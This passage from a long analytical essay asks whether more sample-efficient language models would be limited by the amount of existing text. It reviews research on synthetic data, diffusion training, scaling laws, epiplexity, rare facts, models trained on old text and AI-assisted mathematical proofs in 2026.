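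The researchers compared this with repeating the real text, using models with a few billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. They also trained a model on 20 times as much unique real text. The generated documents produced up to 60% of the improvement that the extra real text did. This is better evidence about large training runs than Slowrun provides, because the runs were thousands of times longer than one pass over Slowrun's text and the repeated-text baseline used the same amount of computing.

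### Training on reasoning about a text

A model can also write out the thinking that a text leaves unsaid. A mathematical proof usually shows the finished steps but not how the author found them, so readers must work that out themselves. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, had GPT-4o mini write these thoughts for mathematical web pages and inserted them into the training text. A model with about a billion parameters trained on this text scored 25.4% on a set of competition problems, compared with 5.7% when trained on the same pages without the thoughts.

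Of these methods, this one comes closest to the idea that a more intelligent model needs fewer documents, because what the model stores depends on its reasoning. If models that reason better write more useful thoughts, greater fluid intelligence would directly reduce the text required.

The large jump in that experiment again depended on a stronger model, and the style of reasoning that model supplied is especially useful for competition problems. But Ruan and colleagues also ran a version without the stronger model. The small model wrote several possible thoughts for each passage, kept those that made the actual text easiest to predict, trained on them, and repeated the process. It improved over at least three rounds, and gained more when it could try more thoughts per passage. In this version, extra computing did substitute for data, though the effect so far is small.

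*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on up to 100 billion tokens of general text and reported about a threefold gain in data efficiency. An existing reasoning model wrote the thoughts, and the reported gain doesn't account for the data used to train that model. A developer who already has such a model can reasonably ignore that data, since it has already been used. But the threefold figure overstates how much the method reduces the data needed to build such an ability in the first place.

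### Cellular automata and the value of text without meaning

Some useful training data contains no human knowledge. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule, with each cell's next state depending on its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) produced many such rules from small random neural networks. Before training a language model on text, they trained it to predict how grids following these rules would develop. Each sequence follows a new rule, so memorising earlier sequences helps little, and the model has to infer the rule from the steps it has just seen.

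After a warm-up on 164 million tokens from the automata, the model trained on ordinary text. It learned up to 1.6 times faster than a model without the warm-up, and its final predictions were up to 6% better. A warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. This fits the finding that ordinary models develop in-context learning only after billions of tokens of text. Training on the automata may develop the same ability sooner.

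The data takes little computing to produce and no stronger model is involved, so this is one of the few methods that reduce the amount of text needed without much extra computing. Its gain is also small and comes at the beginning of training. A head start of a fixed size would matter less and less over a run of trillions of tokens, because the model would have acquired the same habit early on anyway.

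### Whether diffusion models learn more from repeated text

Most language models predict text from left to right, so every pass over a page trains them on the same prediction tasks. When training a diffusion language model, the program hides a random share of the tokens, sometimes a few and sometimes nearly all, and the model predicts them from the rest. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same page gives the model new prediction tasks.

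Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that repeated text remained almost as useful as new text for about 100 epochs when training diffusion models, compared with about four for ordinary autoregressive models. Ni, Liu and colleagues reported similar results the same year in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Their billion-parameter diffusion model kept improving over hundreds of passes through the same billion tokens. Autoregressive models learned faster at first, but started to overfit and fell behind.

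It is less clear that diffusion itself causes the improvement. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed one ingredient at a time and found that random masking accounted for most of the benefit. Other ways of disturbing or restraining an ordinary model, including stronger weight decay, produced similar gains. This explanation is persuasive because it agrees with results from quite different experiments. Kim's team showed that ordinary models do badly on repeated text at the usual weight decay, so a comparison at that setting favors diffusion. When Xu and colleagues added masking to carefully tuned ordinary models, the benefit was equivalent to having only about 1.3 times as much text.

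Diffusion models also need much more computing than ordinary ones to do equally well on fresh text. Developers with plenty of text would not need their data efficiency, and those short of text can get much of the benefit by masking the inputs of an ordinary model.

### Whether the gains would last at trillions of tokens

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the ensemble's estimated multiple stayed above five. They then fitted a data scaling law to each method. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the fitted loss floors were between 1.89 and 1.96. If the true exponents and floors are equal, the multiple is the same for any amount of text.

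The fits can't establish this for trillions of tokens. At 200 million tokens, the estimated gap between standard training and the ensemble is 0.58. With an exponent of 0.235, it would shrink about 15-fold, to 0.04, by 20 trillion tokens. The fitted floors differ by up to 0.07, more than the remaining gap, so a small error in them could double the advantage at that scale or turn it into a disadvantage. Q Labs rightly calls the scaling of Slowrun's methods "an open empirical question".

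Its researchers have since proposed an answer. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present a scaling law that covers repeated text and ensembles together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

R counts all passes over the U unique tokens, including the first, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The first four terms resemble Lovelace and colleagues' law. The last term is the benefit of the ensemble, which is zero when M = 1.

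According to this law, the best use of 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations is an ensemble with over a quadrillion parameters in total, about 7,000 times as many as the 20-token rule gives. Vegesna and colleagues compare this with the brain, which has about 500,000 connections for every word a person takes in, and suspect that models learn inefficiently because they are far too small.

This challenges but doesn't yet refute Patel's argument that size explains little of the gap between people and models, which relied on a law for models that read everything once. Such laws give the best model size for a given budget, and that size can be enormous even if it only modestly reduces the text needed. The extrapolation is also very long, because the experiments behind these laws use datasets thousands of times smaller than 5 trillion tokens.

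Cost is the more certain obstacle. The recommended 10^29 operations are about 13,000 times what the 20-token rule would use on the same text. Scaling up Slowrun's methods directly would be even more expensive, because if model size grows in proportion to the text, the computing needed for training grows with the square of the amount of text. The April record used about $4,000 worth of computing at the price Q Labs gives for its baseline. Applying the same recipe to DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would cost around $450 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

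Developers of the largest models can still adopt the parts that require little extra computing. In Mandal and colleagues' control runs, saving four snapshots during the last of four epochs and averaging them lowered the loss from 3.365 to 3.326 with no additional training. Splitting the same four epochs among four separate models gave a much higher loss, 3.687, because none of them had been trained enough to be worth averaging. At trillions of tokens, where even four epochs require a lot of computing, ensembles are likely to bring only modest gains like the one from averaging snapshots.

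For small and costly datasets, by contrast, extra computing is cheaper than more text. A 12-fold gain in data efficiency on 100 million tokens is equivalent to 1.1 billion tokens of additional text. People typing 40 words a minute would need about 370,000 hours to write that much. Even at $10 an hour, that would cost $3.7 million, roughly a thousand times the price of the computing. Experts charge far more, so heavy training on each document is most attractive for the specialised material that developers now have to commission.

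## The argument that more text adds words rather than knowledge

Better training methods help a model learn more of what a document contains. The counter-argument concerns how much there is to learn. It has four premises:

1. Text records what people know.
2. Documents on the same subject largely restate one another.
3. Past some point, a new document therefore brings new wording and few new facts.
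4. A model that learns more from each document reaches that point sooner.

If these premises are true, greater sample efficiency would make the existing stock of text more than enough, but it would add nothing to what that text contains.

Hartmann (2023) makes one version of this argument in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post arguing that AI systems cannot improve themselves explosively. Hartmann writes that a person with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest will be very good at identifying plants but won't suddenly discover quantum physics. In the same way, a model trained only on pictures of trees could make no progress in quantum physics, even with 100 times today's computing power.

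The tree example shows that computation can't make up for data that lacks the relevant information. But language models train on text that covers quantum physics at length, so the example doesn't show that they are close to such a limit. To argue that they are, Hartmann relies on the idea that books and the web already condense what people have learned over centuries. He thinks a model would gain little from training on recordings from cameras and microphones worn by everyone, though it might get better at gossip or learn about discoveries a year before publication.

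He also points out that models need exponentially more data for steady improvement, so the text that developers haven't yet used would help only a little. A better learner can avoid these shrinking gains if they occur because the model learns slowly, but not if they occur because documents repeat one another.

A reader raised roughly this objection, pointing out that people need far less data. Hartmann agreed that someone would probably find a more efficient algorithm, but said that once a model had learned all the text, the growth of knowledge would limit it. This reply is better than the original argument because it doesn't depend on models staying inefficient.

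### Words, information and knowledge

Tokens measure only the length of a text. Copying a document doubles the number of tokens and adds nothing else.

Information, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, measures how surprising an outcome is. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and a less likely outcome carries more. A language model's loss is the same kind of quantity, calculated with natural logarithms and the probabilities the model assigns.

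By this measure, a string of 1,000 random letters carries about 4,700 bits if each letter is equally likely to be any of 26. A thousand characters of ordinary text carry only about 600 bits, if there are four characters to a token and the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.69 is right. The random string therefore has nearly eight times as much information, but it contains no facts, and studying it wouldn't help anyone predict the next random string.

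Shannon's measure also doesn't distinguish new facts from new phrasing, because a reader can't predict either. For the same reason, loss is a poor guide to whether a model is gaining knowledge. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model that was further trained for 100 epochs on documents about particular people, places and other entities. Its predictions of text improved and then levelled off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed.

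To count facts directly, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." They measure a collection of facts by the fewest bits that could encode it. A birthday drawn from 200 years, 12 months and 28 days takes about 16 bits to encode, no matter how many sentences state it.

They believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20.5 billion words without overlaps, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of such knowledge. At the Chinchilla floor, that much text would carry about 60 billion bits of Shannon information. On these rough figures, factual knowledge makes up less than a quarter of the information even in this dense material. The rest is wording and anything that can't be expressed as a name, an attribute and a value, such as the steps of an argument.

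A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this in an earlier part of the same series, using invented biographies. Models that had seen only one version of each biography could recite it almost perfectly but couldn't answer questions about it. The researchers tested whether they could predict the person's employer from the model's internal state at each point in a biography. They could do so about 2% of the time just after the person's name, and almost always just before the employer's name. The model had learned that this employer came after a certain birthday, university and degree subject, but had not connected it with the person. After the model was trained on five reworded and reordered versions, the researchers could predict the employer from its internal state just after the name.

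### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much there is to learn from data by its epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

The definition comes from data compression. To send a dataset X in as few bits as possible, a sender can first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one. A longer program can capture more patterns and so shorten the second part. The program has to run within a fixed number of steps, T. Finzi and colleagues take the program P* that minimises the expected total:

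|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, which for P* is the epiplexity. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to the learner.

For the random string, the best program gives every letter the same probability. This program is very short, and a longer one would do no better, so the epiplexity is close to zero and all 4,700 bits are entropy. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both terms are small. The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good random number generator. A short program produces that output from a secret starting number, but a learner without the number can't find the pattern in any reasonable time, so the output is random to that learner.

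Under this definition, a fact that appears only once adds almost no epiplexity. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits. Storing it in the program adds 33 bits and saves 33 bits each time the number appears, so storing it reduces the total only if the number appears more than once. A directory that lists each number once therefore contains many facts but has almost no epiplexity. Epiplexity does, however, include grammar and patterns of reasoning, which no list of facts would contain.

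Epiplexity can also change when the facts stay the same. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained on this version absorbed more structure. They solved chess puzzles as well as models trained on the other version, and were much better at judging which side was ahead. This result weakens the premise that models can learn little from a document with no new facts, because these models learned something useful from the same facts in a different order.

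The researchers estimate epiplexity from the training loss by adding up how far the loss at each token was above its final value. Random strings and simple patterns both score near zero, because the loss never falls on the former and falls immediately on the latter. Ordinary text scored higher than chess games, which scored higher than small images, where over 99% of the information was random.

The same method can be applied to the Chinchilla law. For a very large model that reads D tokens once, the total comes to

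S = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1−β)

With the original constants, a trillion tokens contain about 100 billion bits of structure, after converting from natural logarithms. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would contain about 12 times as much. Each doubling of the text adds about 65% more structure, so the structure per token falls by about 18%. This decline supports the premise that documents partly restate one another, but it is slow and has no sharp turning point, so it doesn't support the idea that new documents eventually add almost nothing.

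However, the estimate depends on the learner as well as the text. A model that learns slowly has a high loss for longer, so it appears to find more structure. A more sample-efficient model would give a lower estimate for the same text, but nobody knows how much lower.

### How quickly new facts run out

A simple calculation shows what the counter-argument assumes. Suppose that a document on some subject mentions fact i with probability p_i, regardless of what other documents mention. One document leaves the fact out with probability 1 − p_i, and n documents all leave it out with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of distinct facts in n documents is therefore the sum over all facts of

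1 − (1 − p_i)^n

Suppose a hypothetical subject has 11,110 facts. Ten of them are so basic that each appears in half of all documents. Another 100 each appear in 5% of documents, 1,000 in 0.5%, and 10,000 in 0.05%. The average document then mentions 20 facts, five from each group. The last column of the table is for a learner that needs to see a fact 100 times to learn it.

| Documents | Distinct facts mentioned | New facts in the next document | Facts known after 100 mentions each |
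|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 149 | 12.7 | 0 |
| 100 | 991 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5,039 | 3.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 11,043 | 0.03 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 11,110 | almost 0 | 1,110 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,110 | almost 0 | 11,110 |

After 10,000 documents, a learner that needs only one mention knows nearly every fact. The next document still mentions 20 facts, but the learner has to read about 30 more documents to find a new one. The counter-argument is about this situation.

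After the same 10,000 documents, the slow learner knows 110 facts, and it needs about 250,000 documents to catch up with the fast learner. If only 10,000 documents exist, the fast learner ends up knowing 100 times as much. The counter-argument is right that efficiency adds nothing to the text, but efficiency can greatly increase what a model learns from it. The text limits only a model that has already learned the rare facts.

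The calculation is also very sensitive to facts rarer than any in the example. Suppose there are another 100,000 facts, each of which appears in one document in 20,000. The average document then mentions 25 facts instead of 20. After 10 documents, the next one adds 17.7 new facts instead of 12.7, but after 10,000 documents, the next one adds about three instead of 0.03.

The facts in real documents aren't drawn independently. Many contain text copied from other documents, so new facts run out sooner. Some are about obscure subjects and consist mostly of rare facts, so a developer who selects documents carefully can find new facts much faster than one who picks at random.

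### Facts that few documents mention

The premise that new documents eventually bring few new facts is weakest for rare knowledge. In their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe knowledge on the web as following a steep power law, in which a few facts appear extremely often and most appear rarely. With such a distribution, more documents can keep adding new facts for a very long time, though nobody has measured how long.

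Language models learn these rare facts poorly. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) matched quiz questions with the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. The more such documents a model was trained on, the more likely it was to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

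That estimate is for models from 2022 and earlier, but later experiments with small models found a similar pattern. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, how often an entity had appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether further training could teach a model updated facts about it. For several rare entities, no model tested could learn the updated facts. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed individual facts through pretraining, suggests that when a fact first appears and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

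Adding text indiscriminately can make rare facts harder to learn, which is worse than adding no knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk. When the model saw each useful fact 100 times, the junk cut the useful knowledge it stored by a factor of 20. With 1,000 exposures, the factor was only 1.3. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful document, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold.

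Existing text therefore contains rare facts that models have not absorbed, and better learning would help them do so. A cheaper alternative is to let the model look things up. The 2022 study found that giving models relevant documents along with the question made them less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in training. A developer who only wants correct answers about obscure subjects may prefer a search engine to a better learning algorithm.

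### How many times a model must see a fact

The premise that documents restate one another is easy to accept for common facts. Allen-Zhu and Li think one pass through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. If a thousand mentions are enough, the other 99.9% are unnecessary, but today's models still learn from the first thousand.

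*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes measuring sample efficiency this way, by how accurately a model recalls facts after seeing them a given number of times. This is hard to do with ordinary training text, because a page can mention a person without stating the fact being tested. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company sells silver-plated bicycles, and adding short documents about them to the pretraining text. On four-choice questions, a model with 360 million parameters improved from 34% correct to 96% as the number of exposures rose. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000. The documents averaged about 20 tokens, so teaching the model one simple fact this thoroughly took about 20,000 tokens.

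Allen-Zhu and Li arrived at a similar number by measuring storage. Models held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. By their estimate, a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. Capacity to store facts is unlikely to limit the largest models.

The need for repetition may be one reason training sets are so large. Wikipedia and the textbooks come to about 26 billion tokens. Repeating them 1,000 times would take 26 trillion tokens, close to the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. The match is partly a coincidence, since those training sets also contain much other material, and facts already recur within the textbooks. But a model that learned each fact from a single presentation could learn the same material from less than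 a thousandth of DeepSeek's text.

Repeating one document is a poor substitute for restating its facts in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even a large model trained on each biography 1,350 times could answer almost no questions about people who weren't covered in its question-and-answer training. Current models need varied wording to make a fact usable, so a document that only restates known facts is still useful for training them. This weakens the argument that models have nothing to learn from text without new facts.

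However, the variety doesn't have to come from human writers, because another model can rewrite the documents. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixing questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining from the start. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although it had seen only one version of each of their biographies. Redundant text therefore helps current models, but a developer short of text can get the same benefit in other ways.

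O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found that varied wording also helps a model retain facts it learned earlier. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters twenty invented facts, one after another. One version of the training repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, and the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and everyday consequences. At the end, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts with varied training and 1% with repetition.

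Whether the model kept a fact depended on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it, while how they taught the fact itself made no clear difference. When they taught ten later facts by repetition, accuracy on an earlier fact fell to 8% or 9%, compared with 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. Much of the forgotten knowledge was still there in some form. Training had raised the probability the model gave to each fact's original statement, and for facts the model could no longer answer any questions about, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

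When the original model was given a fact in its prompt, it answered 91% of questions correctly, although the marking was more lenient. One statement was usually enough for the model to understand and use the fact. Training therefore needs hundreds of exposures mainly because of how it changes the model's parameters, rather than because the text is hard to understand. A better training method might fix this.

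### The same fact in another language

Documents that state the same fact in different languages are an extreme case of restatement. A bilingual person who learns something in Arabic can usually say it in English. Gaber and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of Arabic and English text and varied how often each invented fact appeared in each language. Seeing a fact in one language was worth only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%.

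This happens even without differences in grammar or culture. The researchers also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the token number given to each word, and facts still did not carry over from one copy to the other. Converting Arabic word by word into English tokens before training raised the figure for the smaller model from 0.9% to 12.6%.

Models like these learn a fact that appears in two languages almost as two separate facts, so the training text is less repetitive for them than it would be for a bilingual reader. A better learner would treat the two as one and run out of new facts sooner, as the counter-argument predicts. It would also be able to use in every language a fact that the text states in only one, so it would gain more usable knowledge from the same documents.

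### Knowledge that people have yet to write down

Text records what people know only up to a certain date, and research keeps adding to both the knowledge and the text. Hartmann accepts this but expects the additions to come slowly. He writes that growth in the number of scientific papers is starting to flatten, that breakthroughs are becoming rarer in many fields, and that drug discovery keeps getting harder. Above all, testing a hypothesis in the real world takes time, however quickly a model can generate one. He does not measure how fast knowledge grows, and counting papers would not measure it either, because papers also repeat one another.

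New text now also records discoveries made by models, such as OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. This weakens the premise that text is limited to human knowledge, at least in mathematics, where checking a result doesn't require a laboratory.

The number of exposures matters most for new research. A new result usually appears first in a single paper, in one language and in its authors' words. A model that needs hundreds of varied mentions can't reliably learn the result through ordinary pretraining until other people have written about it many times, which never happens for most results.

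## What could be inferred from existing text beyond what people know

Two documents can together imply something that neither author knew and no reader has noticed. A model that learned from both could draw that conclusion without any new text. So, contrary to the counter-argument, a model could learn things from human text that no person knows.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* explains that if some articles link A with B and others link B with C, a researcher can look for a link between A and C that nobody has proposed. In Swanson's best-known example, A was dietary fish oil, B was a set of changes in the blood, such as lower viscosity, and C was Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which cold sharply narrows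 the blood vessels in the fingers and toes. There were about 1,000 articles on fish oil and 2,000 on Raynaud's, and the two groups appeared isolated from each other. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

In a 1989 letter, Swanson reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients and concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure" and delay attacks. The result agreed with his prediction, though a trial that small can't establish that the treatment works. In *Toward discovery support systems* (1996), Gordon and Lindsay replicated the discovery, although they knew in advance which link they were looking for, and developed computer searches for others like it.

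Discoveries of this kind make sample efficiency more valuable than the counter-argument suggests. In the earlier calculation about a hypothetical subject, a slow learner picked up 110 facts from 10,000 documents and a fast learner picked up 11,043. The slow learner can compare about 6,000 pairs of facts and the fast one about 61 million, so knowing 100 times as many facts gives the fast learner 10,000 times as many chances to notice a connection.

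Nearly all of those pairs imply nothing. If one in a thousand suggested a treatment, there would be 61,000 treatments to test, and testing each on 32 patients would take almost two million patients. Swanson formed his hypothesis just by reading published work, but it had to be tested on patients to find out whether it was true.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer from little evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made the far bolder claim in *That Alien Message* (2008) that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently compared with what is possible. In the story, humanity receives a coded transmission from another universe a little at a time. Statisticians, cryptographers and physicists work out the encoding, find that the transmission contains pictures, and invent theories of physics to explain them. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a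 falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied that many theories fit the same few observations. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 1 and 4 units at times 0, 1 and 2. The law d = t² fits all three frames, but so does

d = t² + c × t(t − 1)(t − 2)

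for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all three times. At time 3 the laws disagree. The simple one predicts 9 units, while c = 1 gives 15 and c = −1 gives 3. A fourth frame would settle the value of c, but someone could then add a term that is zero at all four times.

The usual answer is to prefer simpler theories. In the version that Yudkowsky has in mind, a reasoner gives each theory a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, then updates on the evidence:

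odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under theory 1 / probability under theory 2)

This rules out the strange laws with a large c, but it also favours Newton's law of gravity over general relativity, which takes more symbols to write. For a falling apple, the two theories differ by less than a billionth of the distance fallen, which no webcam could detect. The ratio in brackets is therefore 1, and the odds in Newton's favour don't change, however long the superintelligence thinks.

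Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the list of theories, so titotal's objection doesn't refute him. But it does limit the claim's importance, because a reasoner with too little evidence could have an excellent list and still be unable to tell which theory is true.

Physicists have faced the same difficulty with much better data. Asimov Press gives the example of the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, in which physicists looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance then thought to carry light, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. Repeating the experiment more precisely could not have shown which explanation was right.

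### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky also argues, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that training a model to predict human writing need not limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote it. His example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes.

Suppose a line in a list gives 8051, followed by its prime factors, 83 and 97. The person who made the list only had to multiply 83 by 97. A model predicting the line is given 8051 first and has to factor it to be sure that 83 comes next, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. A model that guessed evenly among the 24 primes small enough to be the smaller factor of 8051 would have a loss of about 3.2 on that number, while a model that could factor would have a loss close to zero.

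He is right that the task has no ceiling at human ability, but a model can greatly reduce its loss without acquiring the ability that perfect prediction would need. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), summarising an article from *Nature* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a test by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave an AI model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each system. The model was specialised for orbits and could not reason aloud as a language model can, so the test is mainly evidence about what prediction training produces by default.

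Reasoning also can't predict some text exactly. When a paper reports a measurement, the number comes from an instrument. If nothing written earlier implies that number, even a perfect reasoner can only give a range. The remaining uncertainty is part of E, the floor on loss in the Chinchilla law.

### Models trained only on old text

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 the published record already included Riemann's geometry of curved spaces, special relativity, and measurements of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. A model that succeeded would have inferred from existing text something that nobody yet knew.

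Several groups have trained models on old text, and none has come close to this. Zhang reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on pre-1900 text. Hla described to it phenomena that physicists of the time could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, imitating the physics writing of the period without following the physics.

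In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They tested whether it could write Python, a language invented about 60 years after its cut-off, by putting example programs in its prompt and allowing 100 attempts per problem. It solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of this kind improve slowly with size, and an otherwise identical model trained on modern web pages does much better.

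These models are too weak for Hassabis's test. Talkie was trained on less than 1% as much text as DeepSeek, and much of that text contains scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on conventionally scanned text was only 30% as effective as training on human transcriptions, for the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. The researchers think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text, and no more can be written. A fair version of the test may therefore require a more sample-efficient learner.

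Later knowledge also leaks into the training text through wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, can give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures this problem in TypewriterLM using descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The model is worse at predicting descriptions of events after its cut-off, as it should be, but its predictions start to worsen for events shortly before the cut-off, probably because people had not yet written much about them. A leak would matter a great deal in Hassabis's test because a single page on curved spacetime could reveal the answer.

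A cheaper approach is to give modern models papers published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents this way on research tasks based on 30 papers, and reports that the agents "falter" on the newer papers. This is consistent with the agents relying on remembered results. However, the sample is small, and the results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

Another option is to disguise a discovery so that the model can't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations of the same findings and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Three of the five cases came from the history of science, and the researchers constructed the other two. They replaced every name in the disguised versions, and in one version they also removed the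 statistics on how well each explanation fitted.

| Case | Names given | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein against Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals against twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy against grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

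Relativity was the only case the model still got right when the names were disguised, and the researchers explain that its central formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Remembering the history instead of judging the explanations would account for this pattern, but not for the model's 83% score on the constructed cases when it had the names, because those cases have no history to remember. Meaningful names probably help a model reason as well as recall, much as recognisable ladders and spikes helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. I would want to see the test repeated on a stronger model before concluding much from it.

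In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that the obstacle is fundamental. In his terms, deduction derives consequences from premises, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes a new premise to explain something puzzling. He accepts that a language model could plausibly have done Einstein's deductions if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that it is "structurally incapable" of inventing those assumptions, because there was too little data for induction and premises can't be deduced.

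His historical case is good, but "structurally" is too strong. In ARC-AGI-3, models performed abduction on a small scale by proposing rules for unfamiliar games after seeing only a few moves, then testing and revising them. Nobody has shown whether this can extend to a new theory of physics.

### How AI proved new mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case in which text implies more than people know. The axioms from which nearly all modern mathematics follows fit on a single page, so that page already implies every theorem that anyone will prove from them. Finding the proofs is hard. If a proof takes 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^50 possible sequences, so a mathematician or a model needs good judgement about which ones to try.

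AI systems found many such proofs in 2026. The table's entry for May comes from Zhang. The entries for August come from Quanta Magazine and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The entries for September and November come from *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

| Month | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős |
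| August | Claude proved that at least 67.2% of certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, up from 41.6% |
| August | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to show that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure |
| September | OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with the help of an AI model |
| November | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all of those zeros on the line |

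The zeta result in August is the easiest to separate into what came from reading and what came from reasoning. Anthropic says that Claude drew on decades of research by mathematicians, so its starting point came from reading. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that the search used 31 million tokens of the model's own output, about a millionth as many as in DeepSeek's training text. Claude then produced a version of the proof that a computer could check, and outside experts examined the paper.

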